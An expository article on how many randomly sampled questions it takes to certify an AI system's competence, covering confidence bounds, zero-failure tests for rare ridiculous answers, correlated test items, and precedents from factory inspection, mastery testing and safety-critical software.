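# Certifying Competence by Random Sampling of Questions, and What Explanations Add

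## What does it mean to certify competence across a whole domain of questions?

To certify competence is to conclude from a limited number of answers that a person or machine can answer questions across a whole subject. Schools and licensing boards do this routinely. Developers of AI systems need to do it too, because users will ask a system questions that nobody asked it during testing. Most subjects are far too large to test in full, so the examiner has to use a sample of questions, and its size and how it is chosen limit what the examiner can conclude.

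Even simple arithmetic has too many questions to test them all. Applying the four basic operations to pairs of whole numbers between zero and a million gives about 4 × 10¹² questions, and a machine that answered and checked 1,000 of them a second would need roughly 127 years to finish. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar calculation in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) for a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years, according to the passage reproduced in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*. These subjects are small and well defined, whereas nobody could even list the questions that belong to medicine or world history.

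### The domain and the two-part criterion

The following sections use a model from *Understanding Understanding*, by the computer scientists Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham (2024). The dispute over whether large language models (the systems behind chatbots) understand anything prompted their work. They proposed to settle such disputes by looking only at how well an agent, human or machine, answers questions in a stated domain.

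Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a domain as a set of questions, a probability distribution over those questions, a set of possible answers, and a rule that scores each answer to each question from 0 to 1. The name of a subject does not specify any of these. "Arithmetic" covers different questions for a tenth-grader than for a Fields medallist, so the examiner has to specify the process that generates the questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham add that if a question belongs to the domain, its natural rephrasings should too. Otherwise a system could pass by fitting its answers to one wording.

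The question distribution, meaning the probability of each question, determines how much each mistake affects the average. Suppose the questions ask for the product of two whole numbers, and every whole number up to a million is equally likely. About 90% of the numbers then have six digits, and a question about two single-digit numbers comes up roughly once in ten billion draws. A system could get the whole multiplication table wrong and its average over this domain would barely change. An examiner who cares about questions like 7 × 8 has to give them more weight. The model allows this because the probabilities may reflect how common, important or difficult the questions are.

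Scores between 0 and 1 allow for degrees of error. For 48 × 50, an examiner might award 1 for the correct 2,400, 0.4 for 2,410 and 0 for 7. An answer that scores 0 is a ridiculous answer, which is worse than an ordinary mistake. All ridiculous answers count alike in the model, though Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that one could easily extend the label to a range of very low scores. The distinction between ridiculous answers and ordinary mistakes depends on the scoring rule. If the examiner gave only 1 or 0, even an answer with one wrong digit would count as ridiculous.

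A competent system then has to meet two conditions. Write ans(q) for the system's answer to question q, and S for the score:

- the average of S(q, ans(q)), over questions drawn from the question distribution, is at least PG;
- the probability that S(q, ans(q)) = 0, for a question drawn from the same distribution, is at most RID.

PG is the passing grade, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham give 0.7 as an example. RID is the ridiculousness limit, the highest acceptable probability of a ridiculous answer. They want it to be negligible, for example 0.001.

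Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on nine questions in ten and gives a ridiculous answer, which scores 0, to the tenth. Its average is 0.855, well above 0.7, but its rate of ridiculous answers is 0.1, a hundred times the limit of 0.001. A system that scores 0.5 on every question never gives a ridiculous answer, but it fails because its average is below 0.7.

An examiner can set the ridiculousness limit by working backwards from how the system will be used. If someone wants a 95% chance of no ridiculous answers in 100 questions, then (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ must be at least 0.95, which puts the limit at about 0.0005, or one question in 2,000. For 1,000 questions, the limit falls to about one in 20,000.

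"I don't know" is always a possible answer, and its score depends on the question. It deserves a very low score, perhaps 0, as an answer to 1 + 1, but a high one as an answer to whether P equals NP, an open problem in the theory of computing. Wherever it scores above 0, a system can use it to avoid being ridiculous, but if it usually scores low, a system that always gives it will miss the passing grade. Leyton-Brown and Shoham expect that domains where it scores well on most questions will rarely be of interest. They allow an exception for a domain built to test whether a system knows the limits of its own knowledge, such as one made up entirely of questions about events after its training data ended.

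### Sampling and confidence

Since nobody can ask every question, the examiner draws some at random. In independent random sampling, the examiner draws each question from the question distribution, regardless of which questions came earlier or how the system answered them. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) describes a random procedure of this sort for engineers, who number a set of similar chips to match the items under test, mix them thoroughly in a bowl, and take out as many as the sample requires.

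Questions are chosen at random because an examiner who picks them by hand picks the ones that occur to him. If a system has a weakness that nobody suspects, a hand-made test can miss it, however long the test is. When questions are drawn at random from the domain, a weakness that affects a tenth of the question distribution will show up, on average, in a tenth of the draws, whether or not anyone suspected it.

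A random sample can still mislead by chance, so the examiner must choose in advance a failure probability, δ, which is the highest acceptable probability that the test reaches a wrong verdict. A common choice is 0.05. The examiner then compares the passing grade with a confidence bound, a limit computed from the sample by a method that puts it on the wrong side of the true value with probability at most δ.

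Suppose a system answers 10 random questions and averages 0.9. With δ at 0.05, the method that Leyton-Brown and Shoham use gives a lower bound of about 0.55 for its average over the whole domain. If the passing grade is 0.7, this bound is too low to certify the system, since a weaker system could have been lucky with ten questions. If it averages 0.9 on 100 questions, the bound rises to about 0.81 and the system passes. Sometimes the bounds neither establish nor rule out a passing average, and the procedure gives no verdict until the examiner has asked more questions.

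This calculation does not depend on the size of the domain. If the draws are independent and come from the right distribution, a hundred random questions support the same conclusion whether the domain contains ten thousand questions, 4 × 10¹², or infinitely many. This is why competence can be certified even in subjects that would take centuries to test exhaustively.

Sampling cannot confirm that a system meets a ridiculousness limit of exactly zero. If a system answers every question in the arithmetic domain well except one, to which it gives an absurd reply, and all questions are equally likely, a random sample of 10,000 has about one chance in 400 million of including the bad one. A single ridiculous answer would show that the system exceeds the limit, but a small enough failure rate is always compatible with a sample that contains none. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a second reason for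 allowing rare failures, which is that people allow them in each other. We say that a colleague understands a subject even if he has a rare odd lapse. They also thought the stricter rule unnecessary in practice, since they judged that the language models of 2024 already failed the looser one in demanding domains.

### Older practice in factories and schools

The Bell System needed this reasoning in the 1920s, when it received telephone parts in batches, or lots, and had to decide which lots to accept. The American Society for Quality credits Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories with originating the sampling plans that gave such inspection a scientific basis. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) requires two numbers before inspection begins. The tolerance is the share of defective pieces at which a lot becomes unsatisfactory, and the Consumer's Risk is the probability of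 accepting a lot that is exactly that bad. These correspond closely to the ridiculousness limit and the failure probability.

In their worked example, each lot has 1,000 pieces, the tolerance is 5% and the Consumer's Risk is 10%. The inspector examines 130 pieces and accepts the lot if he finds no more than three defects. Otherwise, he inspects the whole lot. When the usual quality is 1% defective, he inspects about 164 pieces per lot on average, counting the lots that need full inspection.

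When a sample looked bad, a factory could thus check every remaining piece. The 1941 tables also came with a warning that sampling might be unsuitable for characteristics of vital importance wherever full inspection was feasible. Checking every answer in a domain of 4 × 10¹² questions is never feasible, even where a ridiculous answer could do serious harm.

Dodge and Romig also showed that a short, strict test can protect the buyer and still fail many good lots. For lots of 1,000 with a tolerance of 3% and the same 10% risk, the inspector could examine 75 pieces and allow no defects, or examine 170 and allow two. Both plans protect the buyer equally. But when only 0.45% of the pieces are defective, the short plan sends 29% of lots to full inspection and the longer one only 4%. The short plan therefore requires more inspection overall, an average of 340 pieces per lot against 205. A short,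 strict test of a system's competence can likewise fail many good systems.

A buyer would most like to know what share of the lots he receives are bad. That depends on how many bad lots the producer submits, which the inspector may not know, so Dodge and Romig promised only that a bad lot would rarely pass inspection. The failure probability has the same limitation. Suppose that 1,000 systems, 900 of them incompetent, take a test that 5% of incompetent systems pass. Forty-five incompetent systems will pass. Even if all 100 competent systems pass as well, 45 of the 145 certificates, nearly a third, will be wrong.

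Educational testing arrived at a similar model in a different way. Most familiar examinations compare students with one another, but in the 1960s and 1970s some researchers wanted tests that would establish whether a student had mastered a defined body of material, regardless of how classmates did. *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests* (Hively, Patterson and Page, 1968) applied this idea to arithmetic. *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests* (Hambleton and Novick, 1972) treated mastery as roughly the proportion of items in the domain that a student could answer correctly. Teachers can't set every item, so they set a few and estimate the proportion from the student's answers. The student counts as a master if the estimate reaches a threshold.

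Hambleton and Novick treated one of the two possible mistakes as more serious than the other. Passing a student who has not mastered the material may undermine everything he learns next, while holding back one who has mastered it wastes his time. In their example, the first mistake is eight times as serious as the second, and the test results make it 85% probable that the student has mastered the material. The expected loss is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 from passing him and 0.85 from holding him back, so the teacher should hold him back. The teacher should pass him only if the probability of mastery is above about 89%. Dodge and Romig declined to promise a probability of this kind. Hambleton and Novick proposed improving the estimate with information about the other students in the group, but an examiner of a new AI system may have no such group.

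Researchers soon began to study how long a mastery test has to be. Millman (1973) addressed the question in *Passing Scores and Test Lengths for Domain-Referenced Measures*, and in *Test Length and Accuracy of Pass/Fail Decisions in CRM*, de Gruijter (1985) corrected an inaccurate formula for the minimum length.

Professional licensing has a concept similar to the ridiculous answer. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011) described a growing interest in "domain critical errors", mistakes so serious that a candidate who makes one should not get a licence, however good the rest of the performance was. They also reported that practitioners urge caution about the method. The rule applies to errors that a candidate happens to make during the examination, whereas the ridiculousness limit applies to the rate of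 such errors over the whole domain. The public will encounter errors at that rate, and a short examination can leave it almost entirely unknown.

### What Leyton-Brown and Shoham claim

The mastery tests were mainly about general competence, and the factory plans were mainly about rare defects. Leyton-Brown and Shoham set requirements for both, and they make three claims about the result.

They offer the two-part criterion as a definition of understanding, on the pragmatist view that a concept has no meaning beyond its observable consequences. A reader can reject that view and still use the criterion as a standard of competence. They also claim that a random sample of questions can show whether a system meets the criterion, with any chosen failure probability. The sample has to be large, mostly because of the limit on ridiculous answers.

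Finally, Leyton-Brown and Shoham claim that explanations can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose a system answers one multiplication question and explains its answer by giving the exact program it used. An examiner who finds the program correct could credit the system with every multiplication question in the arithmetic domain, a quarter of all the questions if the four operations are equally likely, and spend the rest of the test on the other three operations. This assumes, as they acknowledge, that the system used the procedure it gave and would apply it reliably to every other question the procedure covers.

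## How many questions show that the average score is high enough?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate their confidence bounds with the Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability theory.

### The Chernoff bound

Suppose that every answer scores either 1 or 0 and that a system's true average is y. The examiner asks n independent questions and the system averages x, which is higher than y. The Chernoff bound limits how often luck of this kind occurs. The probability of an average of x or more is at most e^(−n·d(x, y)), where

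d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The quantity d is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability x and one that lands heads with probability y. It is zero when x equals y and grows as the two move apart. For a true average of 0.7 and an observed average of 0.9, d is about 0.116, so with 26 questions the bound is e^(−3.02), a little under 5%.

The proof is short. Pick a positive number λ and replace each score s with e^(λs), which is always positive. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity reaches c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. Now multiply the n transformed scores together. Because the questions are independent, the mean of the product is (1 − y + y·e^λ)ⁿ, and an average of x or more makes the product at least e^(λxn). The probability of such an average is therefore at most

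[(1 − y + y·e^λ) / e^(λx)]ⁿ.

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the λ that minimizes the expression. This λ satisfies e^λ = x(1 − y) / (y(1 − x)), and substituting it gives e^(−n·d(x, y)).

The same bound holds with partial credit, for any scores between 0 and 1. Between s = 0 and s = 1, the curve e^(λs) lies below the straight line that joins its ends, so a system with fractional scores has a mean of e^(λs) no larger than that of a right-or-wrong system with the same average score.

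To get confidence bounds, the examiner works backwards. He knows x and wants the values of y that would not make his result too improbable, which are those with d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. Leyton-Brown and Shoham name the two ends of this range:

- L(x, n, δ) is the smallest such y, the lower bound;
- U(x, n, δ) is the largest such y, the upper bound.

Neither L nor U has a simple formula, but a computer can find both quickly because d(x, y) only rises as y moves away from x. L would be above the true average in at most a fraction δ of repeated tests, and U would be below it in at most a fraction δ.

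### Passing, failing and no verdict

In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's Procedure 4.1, a system meets the grade condition for a pass if L(average, n, δ) is at least PG, and it fails if U(average, n, δ/2) is below PG. If neither holds, there is no verdict on the average. Their bounds for two observed averages at δ = 0.05 are as follows.

| Questions | Lower bound, average 0.9 | Upper bound, average 0.9 | Lower bound, average 0.5 | Upper bound, average 0.5 |
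|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.999 | 0.164 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.962 | 0.379 | 0.633 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.924 | 0.461 | 0.543 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.488 | 0.514 |
| 100,000 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.496 | 0.504 |

With 100 questions, the bounds around an average of 0.9 are 0.15 apart and those around 0.5 are 0.25 apart, because scores can vary less when their average is near either end of the scale. If the passing grade is 0.7, a calculation with the same functions shows that 100 questions are too few to decide between a pass and a fail when the average is between about 0.57 and 0.81. With 1,000 questions, that range narrows to 0.66 to 0.735. Leyton-Brown and Shoham conclude that 1,000 questions are often enough to assess an average.

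By their Theorem 1, the procedure's verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The full procedure also tests the rate of ridiculous answers, so a pass requires both conditions to hold, while one bad result is enough for a fail. A pass therefore uses all of δ for each condition, while a fail uses only half of δ for each.

A system whose average is too low to be competent can pass only if it meets the grade condition by luck, which happens with probability at most δ. It must also meet the condition on ridiculous answers, which can only make a wrong pass less likely. The same reasoning applies to a system with a good average that gives too many ridiculous answers. A competent system, however, can fail either condition by bad luck. If each failure has probability at most δ/2, the probability of failing at least one condition is at most δ. Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that the split need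 not be equal, so long as the two parts add up to no more than δ.

The paper's own proof of the first half bounds only the probability that both conditions mislead the examiner at once, so it doesn't cover a system that violates only one requirement. The argument above covers that case too, so the theorem still holds.

### The margin sets the cost

A system passes once the number of questions n reaches ln(1/δ) / d(x, PG). With a passing grade of 0.7 and δ at 0.05, an observed average of 0.90 requires 26 questions, 0.75 requires 486, and 0.71 requires about 12,500. When the margin between the average and the passing grade is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, because d(x, PG) is roughly proportional to the square of the margin.

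Lowering the failure probability δ adds comparatively few questions, because the number required depends on δ only through its logarithm. For an observed average of 0.75, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of questions from 486 to 1,121, so the test is only 2.3 times as long although the allowed probability of a wrong pass is fifty times smaller. An examiner can therefore be nearly certain about a system that is clearly good, but certifying one that barely deserves to pass may cost more than anyone wants to pay.

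These figures start from the observed average, which the examiner does not know when he plans the test. If a system's true average is 0.75 and he asks 486 questions, the observed average will fall below 0.75 about half the time, and the system will then get no certificate. To give such a system a 90% chance of passing, which statisticians call the test's power, he needs about 1,100 questions if each answer is scored as either right or wrong. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, recommends using a power analysis to judge whether a set of questions is large enough, and weighing power against budget when choosing the number of questions.

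### Other ways to compute the bound

Hoeffding's inequality is easier to use than the Chernoff bound. It replaces d(x, y) with 2(x − y)², which is never larger, and so gives a lower bound simple enough to work out by hand, the observed average minus √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). The margin is wider than with the Chernoff bound, especially when the average is near 0 or 1.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham compare the two methods in an appendix, but they print Hoeffding's margin as √(ln(1/δ) / n), without the 2 in the denominator. This makes all their Hoeffding margins too wide by a factor of √2. For an average of 0.9 on 100 questions, they give a lower bound of 0.727, but the correct figure is 0.778. Their Chernoff results confirm the error, because the two methods should give nearly the same bound at an average of 0.5. With 10,000 questions at that average, the Chernoff and corrected Hoeffding lower bounds are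 both 0.4878, while the printed Hoeffding bound is 0.4827. The mistake does not affect Procedure 4.1 or Theorem 1, which rely on the Chernoff bound, but it makes Hoeffding's inequality appear to need twice as many questions as it does.

If every answer is either right or wrong, the examiner can do better than either. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution, so he can calculate exactly how often a system at the passing grade would do at least as well as the one he is testing. Suppose the tested system gets 18 of 20 questions right. A system with a true average of 0.7 would do at least that well with probability 3.5%, which is low enough for the examiner to certify the tested system. With the Chernoff bound, he could only show that this probability is at most 9.8%, which is too high to certify it. The confidence interval based on the exact calculation is called the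 Clopper-Pearson interval.

The most common method is the normal approximation, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the observed average. For a one-sided δ of 0.05, the multiple is 1.645. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. The next table gives the calculated number of questions each method needs to certify a passing grade of 0.7 when answers are scored as right or wrong.

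| Observed average | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Exact binomial | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 38 | 26 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 117 | about 65 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 600 | 486 | about 240 | 203 |
| 0.71 | about 15,000 | about 12,500 | about 5,800 | about 5,600 |

The low question counts in the last column rely on the normal approximation, which is unreliable in small samples. If a system gets 9 of 10 questions right, the approximation gives a lower bound of 0.74, and the examiner certifies the system. Yet a system whose true average is just below 0.7 gets at least 9 of 10 right in about 15% of tests, three times the failure probability that the examiner chose. If all ten answers are right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the method reports a perfect average with no uncertainty.

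Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each, at lengths of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores thousands of times, also missed too often. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which estimates the standard error differently, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely. They advise against the Clopper–Pearson interval because it is wider than necessary.

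That advice suits researchers who want accurate error bars better than it suits a certifier. The simulations average over all true accuracies, while a certifier needs protection against certifying a system whose true accuracy is just below the passing grade. The Bayesian interval was also bound to do well in the main experiment, because the simulated accuracies came from the distribution it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions too, and its coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal approximation, but this doesn't guarantee coverage for each system. The Wilson interval comes close to such a guarantee but doesn't quite provide it. Its one-sided version certifies a system at 0.7 after 12 right answers out of 13, but a system just below that grade does at least that well 6.4% of the time.

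For right-or-wrong scores, the exact binomial test gives the guarantee required for a certificate, with roughly half as many questions as the Chernoff bound when margins are small. The test does not apply to partial credit, where the Chernoff bound remains valid but can require more questions than necessary. For example, the bound requires 486 questions even for a system that scores exactly 0.75 on every question, because it allows for scores that vary as much as their average permits.

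Few researchers report such a calculation yet. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks gave any statistics. Arawjo, too, warns against the bootstrap, based on his simulations of tests with fewer than 100 questions. The software he built from those simulations reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

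### What the failure probability means

Theorem 1 guarantees that an incompetent system passes at most 5% of the time, but it doesn't follow that 95% of certified systems are competent. In the earlier example, where one candidate in ten was competent, nearly a third of the certificates were wrong. If only one in a hundred is competent, then out of 10,000 candidates, 100 competent ones pass and 495 incompetent ones pass by luck, so about 83% of the certificates are wrong.

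A smaller δ fixes this. At δ = 0.001, about 10 of the 9,900 incompetent candidates would pass and 91% of the certificates would go to competent candidates, but the test would be 2.3 times as long.

The 17% is also a worst case, because δ limits the pass rate of a system just below the passing grade, and weaker systems pass far less often. On 100 right-or-wrong questions, Procedure 4.1 requires 81 right answers for a passing grade of 0.7. A system just below 0.7 reaches 81 about 1% of the time, which is less than δ because the Chernoff bound is cautious. A system with a true average of 0.6 does so less than once in 10,000 tests. Most wrong certificates will therefore go to systems just below the passing grade. The risk of a wrong certificate grows if a developer may repeat the test. An incompetent system with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent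 tests.

An examiner who wants the probability that a particular system is competent has to say what he believed before the test. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) had six OpenAI models answer 50 questions ten times each, and used the results to place new models on the scale that the six marked out. Before testing a new model, they treated every position on that scale as equally probable. With 20 questions, the most likely position for each new model had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the positions became hard to tell apart. The result is attractive because it needs so few questions, but the probabilities depend on the starting assumption. They also describe a model's rank among known models, on questions chosen to separate strong models from weak ones, rather than its average score over a domain.

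### When questions are not independent

Every bound so far assumes that the examiner draws each question independently. Real tests often contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text or many versions of one arithmetic problem. If a system misunderstands the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong. The test then provides less information about the system's average score than the same number of independent questions would.

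Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each family and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two questions from the same family. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. It equals the total number of questions if ρ is 0, and falls to the number of families if ρ is 1.

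Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to the statistics of AI testing, showed how much families of related questions can increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for these families made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a test of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on a test of school reading comprehension.

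*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether an examiner can predict, before the test, how much precision is lost when problems share a template. One small language model answered school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. An ordinary 95% interval treats these 100 problems as independent, so its width hardly changed and it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

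The correlation varies with the subject and the system. Qiu also examined 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two projects, though individual systems varied considerably.

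The usual correction estimates the correlation from the test itself, but a test with few families has too little data for this. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. A safer method for a certificate is to draw the families independently, average the scores within each, and apply the Chernoff bound to those averages as if each were a single score. This counts ten templates as ten questions, however many versions of each the system answers. With ten templates, an average of 0.9 supports a lower bound of only 0.55, whereas 100 independent questions would support 0.81. Each family's chance of being drawn must also match its share of the question distribution, and the questions asked from it must be representative of the family. An examiner who can easily write new questions should ask only one from each family.

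Repeated runs raise a similar problem. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Asking it several times removes some of that noise, but the score still depends on which questions the examiner happened to draw. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of the score by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. So 100 questions asked ten times each produce 1,000 answers, but the score is only as precise as one from 250 questions asked once. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would overstate the information in them by a factor of four.

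Miller advises against removing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Doing so tests a different system from the one people will use, and it can make the score vary more across questions. Repeated answers to each question make the average steadier, but they don't narrow the Chernoff bound around it, because that bound uses only the average and the number of questions.

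Repeating the same questions is more useful to someone who cares only about the questions already on the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Enough repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but a certificate for a domain concerns accuracy across the population. In tests of 22 language models, NIST found that intervals for population accuracy were wider, and that two models could differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly across the population. NIST also recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty, which often narrow the intervals further but add assumptions that the evaluator has to check.

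Using the same grader for every answer can make the scores dependent even when the questions are independent. If an AI model marks the answers and is too generous, it may be too generous on all of them, and asking more questions doesn't cancel the error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. In his data, 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. Arawjo recommends that people mark a random subset of the answers, so that the examiner can estimate the grader's bias and correct for it. The correction has its own sampling error, which the examiner has to include in the confidence bound.

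## How many questions show that ridiculous answers are rare enough?

A system that clearly deserves to pass can do so with a few dozen questions, but it takes thousands to show that its ridiculous answers are rare. For example, if a system gives a ridiculous answer to one in 2,000 questions, a test of 100 questions will miss the problem about 95% of the time.

### The zero-failure test

The simplest test certifies a system only if the sample contains no ridiculous answer at all. If a system gives ridiculous answers with probability r, then n independent random questions contain none with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The examiner wants a system at the limit to get through by luck with probability at most δ, so he needs

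(1 − RID)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − RID).

The same formula gives an upper confidence bound on r once a test is finished. If none of the n answers was ridiculous, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ at 0.05, no ridiculous answers in 1,000 questions shows only that the rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

At that δ, ln δ is very close to −3, and ln(1 − RID) is close to −RID when RID is small, so the examiner needs about 3/RID questions. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

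The Chernoff bound gives the same result here, because d(0, y) equals −ln(1 − y). Hoeffding's inequality is much weaker. For the limit that Leyton-Brown and Shoham chose, it requires about 5.7 million clean answers, while the zero-failure test requires fewer than 6,000. They put the Hoeffding figure at over ten million because of the missing 2 in their formula.

Public tests of AI systems are often too short to support the claims people might want to base on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the zero-failure calculation to collections of prompts that try to provoke harmful outputs. Ruling out a rate of one harmful output in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless responses, but the largest collection it reviews has 2,100 prompts. A model with that rate would produce no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used collection, 59% of the time.

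Perfect results on narrow tasks have the same limitation. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain descriptions into a formal engineering notation, and a checker sent back their errors until none remained. All 604 cases succeeded, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5%. That bound is still ten times the limit Leyton-Brown and Shoham had in mind.

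An examiner can discover this problem before running the test. *RubricWorld* (2026), which concerns the instructions given to AI graders, computes the smallest sample that could establish each limit if there were no failures. If the available sample is smaller, it classifies the claim as unsupported, whatever the results.

### How long the clean record must be

A 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer requires a rate of ridiculous answers no higher than 0.00051, or one in 1,950 questions (Leyton-Brown and Shoham give 0.00052). The zero-failure test then requires 5,841 answers with no ridiculous ones among them.

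That is about 58 test questions for every question in the promised run. The ratio is ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 however long the run is, so a promise about 1,000 questions would require about 58,400 test questions. The ratio does depend on how sure the examiner wants to be, and it rises to 458 if he replaces 95% with 99% in both the promise and the test.

The ratio is high because the examiner must be 95% confident that the system's rate of ridiculous answers is low enough to give it a 95% chance of a clean run. A single clean run of 100 questions is weak evidence that the rate is that low, since a system with six times the permitted rate would produce one about 74% of the time.

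For practical purposes, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions, ten times their rule of thumb for estimating the average. They note that no school test could be this long. An AI system can easily answer that many questions, but people have to judge the answers, which they estimate costs $5 to $50 per item. At $10 per item, each test costs $100,000, and they consider this prohibitive because the test has to be repeated whenever the questions change or the developer retrains the model.

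### Good systems often fail the strict test

A system whose true rate of ridiculous answers is well below the permitted limit can still give one in 5,841 questions and fail the zero-failure test. At half the permitted rate, it passes only 22% of the time, and at a tenth, only 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one in 114,000, which is 1/58 of the permitted rate.

Asking 10,000 questions and still allowing no ridiculous answers would make systems under the limit fail even more often. The system at half the limit would pass about 8% of the time, and the one at a tenth of the limit about 60%. The examiner should use the extra questions to allow some ridiculous answers. The next table shows how many questions the test needs for each number of ridiculous answers allowed, using the exact binomial calculation with δ at 0.05. It also shows how often a system with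 a low enough rate would be certified.

| Ridiculous answers allowed | Questions needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,841 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 9,250 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | about 15,100 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | about 33,100 | 77% | over 99.9% |

Allowing three ridiculous answers makes the test 2.6 times as long, or 15,100 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's Chernoff bound, which is no longer exact once a failure occurs, would require about 18,400. At their figure of $5 to $50 per item, judging 15,100 answers would cost roughly $75,000 to $755,000. A system whose rate of ridiculous answers is a tenth of the limit is almost certain to pass this test, but one at half the limit still fails more often than it passes.

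Before the test starts, the examiner has to choose how many ridiculous answers to allow. Suppose he plans to allow none, sees one, and extends the test to 9,250 questions in the hope that there won't be another. A system exactly at the limit can now pass with no ridiculous answers in the original test or with only one in the extended test, so its chance of passing by luck rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

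*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives a real example of this choice. Each input contains about 43,700 events and counts as a success only if the system reads every event correctly. If all 299 inputs succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is just above 99%, but a single failure lowers it to 98.4%. A certificate that allows one failure needs 473 inputs to reach 99%. Errors within an input may be related, so the certificate counts whole inputs rather than the 13 million events in the 299 inputs.

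Showing that a system is bad takes far fewer questions than certifying a good one. If 1% of a system's answers are ridiculous, Procedure 4.1 can usually establish within a few hundred questions that the system exceeds the limit.

### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft and industrial plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing could never demonstrate the reliability that such software needs. Their example was a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for 1,141,550 years on average before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

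The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. The examiner would need three billion clean missions, or about 3.4 million years of operation. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gets the same number for a program that may fail once in a billion runs. It proposes proving most of the program correct and sampling only the inputs the proof does not cover. If those inputs come up less than once in a billion runs, they need no sampling.

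Developers normally find and fix faults as they test, so Butler and Finelli also considered whether they could extrapolate from the resulting improvement. They used data from six programs in an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The corresponding times for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

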